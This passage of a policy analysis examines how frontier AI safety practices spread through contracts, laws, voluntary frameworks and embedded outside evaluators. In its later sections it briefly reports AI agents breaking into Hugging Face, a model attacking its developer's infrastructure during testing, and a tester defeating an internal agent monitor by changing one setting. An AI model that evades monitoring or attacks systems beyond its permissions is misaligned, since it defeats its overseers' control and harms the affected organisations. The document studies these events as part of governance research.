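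Companies usually start by asking a supplier for a document it already has, either a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the supplier's controls on matters such as security and confidentiality, or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Some now also ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Many also send a questionnaire, typically with questions about where the supplier stores data, who can read it, whether the supplier trains models on it and how soon it reports a breach. American universities share a questionnaire called HECVAT, which gained questions on AI in 2025.

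GSA's draft met strong resistance, and GSA published a revision in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revision applies only when a language model processes government data. It replaces the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize" the use of models from American-controlled companies. It also names four roles in the supply chain, from the developer that trains a model to the company that delivers the finished service, and gives each its own flow-down clause.

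Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, stress that under the proposed rules a government contract could bind a frontier developer that never signed it. A consultancy that builds a benefits chatbot on a frontier model, for example, would have to get the model's developer to accept the clause. A small consultancy has little chance of rewriting a frontier developer's standard terms, but the developer may agree if it would otherwise lose every customer that sells to the government.

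### What the contracts leave out

More than half the terms in the table concern the supplier's conduct, so buyers evidently care about more than the product. But most of that conduct affects the buyer's own data or users. None of the terms requires a developer to test whether its models can help someone make biological weapons, to protect its weights to a stated level, or to control how its engineers use unreleased models.

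The federal terms come closest to a development commitment in their provisions on testing. GSA's draft would let the government run its own automated tests on the system at any time, including tests of safety. An agency could use this right to look for dangerous capabilities, but it would be testing the version it had bought, with the supplier's filters in place. The draft would not require the developer to run such tests before release.

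Contracts protect model weights only incidentally. If an agency requires strong security for the servers that handle its data, the copy of the model on those servers is protected too, but thieves would probably target a less secure copy elsewhere in the company. The June revision mentions weights to reassure suppliers that they need not disclose them. CMMC has the same gap because it protects the government's information, which does not include a developer's weights.

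Buyers are even less concerned with how a supplier uses its AI internally. Vought's memorandum encourages agencies to require new versions to meet performance standards before the supplier deploys them, but this covers only versions the agency will use. Contracts for classified work may require more, but the public cannot read them and other buyers cannot copy them.

Buyers could add the missing terms fairly easily. A tender might require an outside tester's report on named dangers, or a security audit of every site where the company stores model weights. The main obstacle is that such terms narrow the agency's choice of suppliers and may raise the price, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the agency. Governments have more reason than companies to accept these drawbacks, because they represent some of those people.

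### Why American companies chose Chinese models

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report by their Republican chairmen on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that American businesses were choosing these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems, reasons that don't concern how the developer tested the model or governs itself.

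Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives some of the report's details. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It runs them on servers in the United States, which suggests that it considered data protection. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. It said that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

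The report is imperfect evidence about buyers in general because the committees chose companies that used Chinese models, so it includes little evidence about companies that considered the models and declined. The chairmen also want Congress to act against Chinese AI. But their critics describe buyers' motives in much the same way. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, defended access to open-weight models partly because they lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

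These purchases also lacked a contract, which procurement terms depend on. According to Bot Mutiny, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a commercial deal with any Chinese developer, and no money had changed hands. They downloaded the weights, so they had no clause to negotiate and nobody to audit. The Professional Services Council, which represents federal contractors, raised the same problem with GSA's June revision, calling its flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models (PSC, 2026).

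Customers further down the supply chain may not know which developer's practices to ask about. Anysphere built one of its main models on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.

The chairmen propose using the government's purchasing power. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists recommendations to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, and to create a standard for recording where models come from. Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would cover federal systems and allow narrow waivers. Leaders of the House China committee had already proposed a law against federal use of AI from foreign adversaries in June 2025, according to *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech* (Baksh and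 Friedman, 2025).

Such a ban would probably change what contractors buy, but it would do little to spread safety practices. Because it depends on a model's origin, it would give neither Chinese nor American developers a reason to improve their testing. The proposed record of origins could be more useful in the long run, because a buyer that knows which models are inside a product can at least ask how their developers made them.

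### When the buyer wants fewer limits

A large customer can also use its bargaining power against a developer's commitments. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two later disagreed about the use of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes. When talks failed, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two legal powers.

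Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco called one of them unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge accepted that the department may reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, but not that it may punish the supplier beyond the contract in dispute (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

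The disputed limits concern what the customer does with the model after buying it. A chemical company might similarly sell a solvent on condition that nobody uses it to make weapons. These limits are not process rules, because Anthropic could train, test and guard Claude in the same way with or without them. However, a limit becomes a product attribute if the developer enforces it by training the model to refuse, and enforcement becomes part of the company's conduct if its staff monitor accounts for breaches.

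Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* places GSA's March draft in the aftermath of this dispute. The draft would have extended the department's position to civilian contracts. It gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited refusals based on a supplier's own policies. However, under the draft, the supplier would not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. A developer might therefore have had to remove a filter but been able to keep refusals trained into the model. The June revision limits the licence to the purposes of each contract.

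The draft would also have required contractors to disclose whether anyone had modified the AI system to comply with a regulatory framework other than the federal government's. A developer that had changed its model for the EU might have worried about how an American official would interpret the disclosure, even though the term did not prohibit such changes.

The dispute does not show that the Pentagon wants developers to test less or guard their weights less carefully. The Pentagon would probably favour strict weight security, since an adversary could use a stolen model against it. A commitment to pause is more vulnerable to pressure from the Pentagon, because a pause could leave the military waiting for a model it wants. The supply-chain designation also increases what a developer loses by refusing a powerful customer. In the earlier example, a developer that turned down the government's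 terms lost $40 million in profit. Under a designation that also binds contractors, it would lose sales to every company that wanted its model for defence work as well.

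## Testing the prediction on frontier safety practices since 2023

Laws, labels, certificates and contracts each cover only some of what AI developers do. Yet since 2023, developers have adopted many safety practices that none of these required. The dates of adoption help to test whether the trade theory of process standards holds for AI.

If the distinction between product and process standards holds for frontier AI, practices that customers can see in the product should have spread first and furthest. Practices hidden inside the company should have spread only where a law, a large buyer or an import condition required them. If developers mainly imitate their rivals, a company should adopt whatever its closest competitors have, probably within months, and it should matter little whether customers can see the practice. If developers act because they expect regulation, adoption should cluster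 shortly before laws take effect. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, California's law took effect in January 2026, and the EU could impose fines from August 2026.

Safety frameworks complicate the test because they are public documents that mostly describe hidden practices. The trade theory might therefore predict that frameworks spread more readily than the practices they describe, as Greenhill and colleagues found for written rules on labour rights.

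### Six practices since 2023

Nobody has counted all the practices in the same way, so the table draws on several sources. The framework dates come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which covers every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the contents of those frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The figures for provenance marks come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), and the figures for government testing come from that study and CSIS. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first cases in which outside evaluators worked inside a developer with access like an employee's. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted Chinese safety disclosures, and China Economic Review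 reported the results in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

| Practice | Closer to | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Production rule, visible as a document | 2 (US) | 5 (US 4, South Korea 1) | 12 (US 9; Canada, South Korea and UAE 1 each) | 13 (China 1 added) |
| System cards | Production rule, partly visible | At least 2 (US) | No full count | No full count | Chinese developers: safety results for 31 of 857 releases since 2021 |
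| Provenance marks | Product attribute | 15 pledges (US 13, Canada 1, UK 1) | 6 of 8 relevant companies in full (US) | No count; Chinese law requires labels from September 2025 | No newer count |
| Agreement to testing by the US government | Production rule, partly visible | 0 | 2 (US) | 2 (US) | 5 (US) |
| Weight security promised in a framework | Production rule | 2 (US) | 4 (US) | 11 (US 9, Canada 1, UAE 1) | No newer count |
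| Internal-deployment controls assessed by embedded outsiders | Production rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (US) |

In companies' written frameworks, hidden practices spread almost as far as visible ones. METR found that all twelve frameworks promised safeguards for released models, eleven promised to protect the weights, and eight set conditions for halting development. The trade theory does not predict this, since customers cannot check promises about hidden practices. Imitation is a simpler explanation, because a company that uses a rival's framework as a template copies both kinds of practice.

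The frameworks are even more precise about security than about the safeguards on released models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 74% for security but only 40% for safeguards against misuse after release. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams could borrow established methods from ordinary cybersecurity. What companies write may therefore depend more on whether a ready-made standard exists than on whether customers can see the result.

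### The Paris deadline

Most of the frameworks appeared because companies had voluntarily agreed to a deadline. In May 2024, Britain and South Korea held an AI safety summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed a set of commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and four more companies joined later. The companies promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds for intolerable ones, and in extreme cases "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

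Seven of the twelve frameworks appeared between 3 and 17 February 2025. They came from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that signatories were still joining the list on 7 February.

Imitation alone cannot explain this cluster. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, which looks like a quick response to a close rival. But Meta published almost 17 months after Anthropic, a week before the summit. Anticipation of legal requirements is also a poor explanation. The first parts of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 February 2025, banned certain uses of AI but did not require frameworks.

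The Seoul commitments resemble the joint rules that Holzinger and Sommerer thought had raised environmental process standards in Europe, except that nobody could enforce the commitments. Nvidia published its framework a week after the summit opened, and by late 2025 eight of the 20 signatories had not published one as promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework, including France's Mistral and the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The other two were IBM, which only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but that the problem was not specific to China.

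After February 2025, the number of published frameworks stopped growing. METR (2025) listed twelve in March 2025, and Zhu found the same twelve in September 2026, although the EU and Californian laws had taken effect in between. Mistral, which signed the EU's Code of Practice, may have given the AI Office a framework that is not public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral last of nine developers and remarked on the contrast with Europe's lead in regulation.

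The laws had a clearer effect on companies that already had frameworks. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework on 19 December 2025, and xAI replaced its framework on 30 December, two days before California's law took effect. In February 2026 Microsoft reduced the minimum frequency of its framework reviews from every six months to every twelve. Microsoft wrote in its list of changes that it did this "to align with regulatory obligations". The law seems to have given Microsoft a reason to require fewer reviews than it had voluntarily promised.

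### Whether companies keep their promises

Writing a commitment takes a company little more than some lawyers' time, so published commitments are weak evidence of what it does. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to mark AI-generated images and audio and to protect unreleased model weights. Apple joined in 2024. To look for evidence of conduct, Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for documents from each company, up to the end of 2024, showing that it had met them.

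The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Provenance marks averaged 92%, partly because half the companies made no images or sound and passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. Weight security averaged 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

These results support the trade theory less strongly than they appear to, because the comparison exaggerates the difference. Some of the 16 companies largely do not develop models, so they have few weights to guard. A fairer comparison uses only the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all received full marks for provenance, and their published scores imply an average of about 44% for weight security.

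Secrecy could explain even that gap. If the six companies met every part of the security commitment but published evidence for only 44% of the parts, they would receive the same scores. They have a good reason not to publish more, since a full description of a company's defences would help attackers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that at least one company had published evidence for each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more. Studies of public documents will make hidden practices look rarer than visible ones even if companies adopt both equally.

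Forum members averaged 74% across all commitments, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Imitation among close peers would produce such a gap, and the Forum publishes technical reports to help members put such commitments into practice. But its members are also among the richest developers and those that governments watch most closely, which could explain their scores without any imitation.

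Safety frameworks are harder to check than the White House commitments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that if a reviewer grades a company directly against its framework, the result may be highly open to interpretation. It suggests that the company could first turn its commitments into specific controls that a reviewer could test.

Stelling and colleagues show that many frameworks give a reviewer little to test. The twelve companies' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These scores measure commitments, not conduct, and the benchmark is demanding for a young industry. But a commitment that a company "may consider" pausing is hard to violate. None of the companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

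Stelling and colleagues also found that companies behind the frontier sometimes made the strongest promises. G42 scored 38% for its governance of risk, while Google DeepMind scored 12% and Meta 15%. One possible reason is that a company without the most dangerous models expects less pressure to keep its promises. If so, counting frameworks overstates adoption most among such companies.

Governments have similarly done more to create arrangements than to check that they work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh with contributions from staff at Chinese developers, assessed 24 countries. Most had relatively good institutions for governing AI but were weaker on testing and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

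### How commitments changed

Companies can also avoid breaking a commitment by revising it. Zhu tracked individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) were weakened, removed or moved to another document.

| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if a model needs stronger security than the company has | Delay only under conditions that depend on competitors |
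| OpenAI | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold where AI progress speeds up substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | The same threshold without the number or the dates |
| Meta | Do not release a model with "high" risk | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
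| xAI | A dishonesty rate below one in two on a named test | General criteria for acceptable risk, with no number |

The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. New and strengthened commitments together slightly outnumber the weakened ones, although a third of the additions came from a single revision by Meta. A count also cannot show whether a new duty to publish a report makes up for a lost duty to pause. Some changes are also smaller than they look. Meta's earlier version already called for staff to reduce a high risk to a moderate one, so the change mainly concerned what the company could do afterwards.

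Companies were more open about improvements than about retreats. In their own accounts of the revisions, they did not clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since people who write lists of changes may be proudest of the new material. The study relied heavily on AI models to classify the changes, and no second person classified them independently. Other models differed on which announcements were clear and which were partial, but they also classified most changes as weakenings.

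California's law requires large developers to justify any material change to their frameworks, but it did not obviously lead companies to identify their changes more clearly. They failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five afterwards. With so few revisions, the difference may be due to chance.

Several commitments now depend on what rivals do. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 let the company justify releasing a model partly by how little risk it added compared with competitors' models. Meta's original thresholds applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Even before revising its framework in 2026, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Stelling and colleagues point out that when companies measure themselves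 against one another, a lower standard at one company lowers the baseline for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum defends some flexibility because fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

Holzinger's model describes this kind of pressure, which falls hardest on the most expensive promise, the promise to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused four leading developers of "moving the goalposts" on pauses. The same companies continued to publish system cards and new versions of their frameworks, which cost far less. This evidence fits the trade theory's premise about cost better than its premise about visibility, because the promise to pause was public from the start and companies still weakened it.

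### Chinese developers

Chinese developers have not widely adopted system cards, which suggests that visibility is not enough to spread a practice. Anyone can read a published safety report, and publishing one takes little extra work once a company has run the tests. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine had results available by launch.

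The companies may have tested other models privately. Measuring a gap between China and the United States would also require the same count for American developers. But the figure shows that a practice can be visible and cheap without becoming common. The American companies in the House committees' report chose Chinese models because they were cheap and easy to customise, so a safety report would probably have brought the developers few extra customers.

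Chinese law has required labels on AI-made content since September 2025, so the law, rather than foreign buyers, can explain why Chinese developers use provenance marks.

Promising to guard model weights makes little sense for a company that releases them openly. In *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, Popa (2026) reports that Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, believes AI security comes from openness, not barriers. A developer who believes this has no reason to copy Anthropic's security commitments, even if it pays close attention to Anthropic. Safety practices may therefore spread by imitation only among companies with similar business models.

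Two Chinese companies became more cautious about releasing their models in late 2026. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk around the start of December, setting stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax withheld some abilities from the public version of its M4 model and offers them only to a limited group of Chinese research institutions. During testing, M4 had found ways to attack MiniMax's infrastructure, and the company then strengthened its internal defences.

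DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments, so the Paris deadline cannot explain its policy, but Chinese government guidance might. In September the national standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which includes safety guidelines for developing models and warns that AI progress may outpace human control. DeepSeek may have expected binding rules to follow. It may also have been copying American developers three years later or, like MiniMax, reacting to what its own models could do. The dates fit all these explanations.

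### Outside assessors inside the companies

The most surprising adoption of 2026 concerned how developers control the models their own staff use. Customers cannot see these controls. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. For example, changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that monitors were much less likely to look at it. Charnock and colleagues note that METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

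After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, work in its offices for six days in July and August to investigate how the agents had behaved. They could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes.

Both companies then promised longer arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact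 confidential information and ask for delays.

The strict version of the trade theory did not predict employee-like access for evaluators, because no law, buyer or import condition required it. The EU's Code normally requires outside evaluation, but remote testing can often satisfy that requirement. Illinois's yearly audits do not begin until 2028.

Imitation seems at first to be the better explanation, but OpenAI, as a company under investigation, had good reason to invite independent experts in whatever Anthropic did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had done so, and OpenAI's agreements came a month after Anthropic's announcement. But OpenAI had already let investigators into its offices before either promise. The two companies had also had similar accidents, and in October both were answering questions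 from the EU about security and outside evaluation.

The accidents cannot be the whole explanation either, since METR's first assessment at Anthropic took place months before the company disclosed its break-ins. But the accidents probably made the idea easier to accept. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had temporarily slowed its model development and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Hosting a few visiting assessors is a small burden by comparison, so a developer might take this precaution out of self-interest, even if it ignored the harm to outsiders.

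Investors could have similar motives, because an accident that delays research also reduces the value of their shares. But they can make demands in private, so their influence is harder to date than a law's. Public accounts of these agreements do not show that investors asked for them, but that is weak evidence that investors did not.

Other developers will provide a better test. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded assessment. If several more companies host assessors within a year, before any law requires it, imitation will be a more likely explanation. If they wait until 2028 and choose the narrowest audit that Illinois accepts, legal pressure will seem more important. Developers' responses to unfavourable reports will also matter. Charnock and colleagues say that some contracts could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish,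 which would let it keep a reputation for openness without much of the risk.

### What so few companies can show

Seven of the twelve frameworks in Zhu's study appeared within 15 days around a single deadline, so they were not independent decisions and count as little more than one event in a study of timing. That leaves about six separate events, too few to compare the effects of imitation, law and visibility statistically. Even if one of these had a strong effect, a single summit's influence on timing could hide it.

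The companies also had advisers in common. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and has since published examples for developers to adapt and compared the frameworks they wrote. It now has staff working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. When two companies adopt the same practice, one may be copying the other or both may be taking METR's advice, and the dates alone do not show which.

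Adoption shortly before a law also doesn't show that a company expected the law. CSIS describes governments and companies as influencing each other. California's legislators wrote a requirement to publish a framework after nine American developers had published one. In that case the practice helped to produce the law, but a researcher who looked only at the dates could easily conclude that companies had adopted the practice because they expected the law.

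Secrecy affects every comparison between the two kinds of practice. Outsiders would rank a company that promises a great deal and does little above one that protects its weights well and says nothing. The embedded assessors may reduce this problem at two companies if they can publish what they find. Researchers will still lack comparable evidence from developers that admit no assessors, and these developers may well have the weakest controls.
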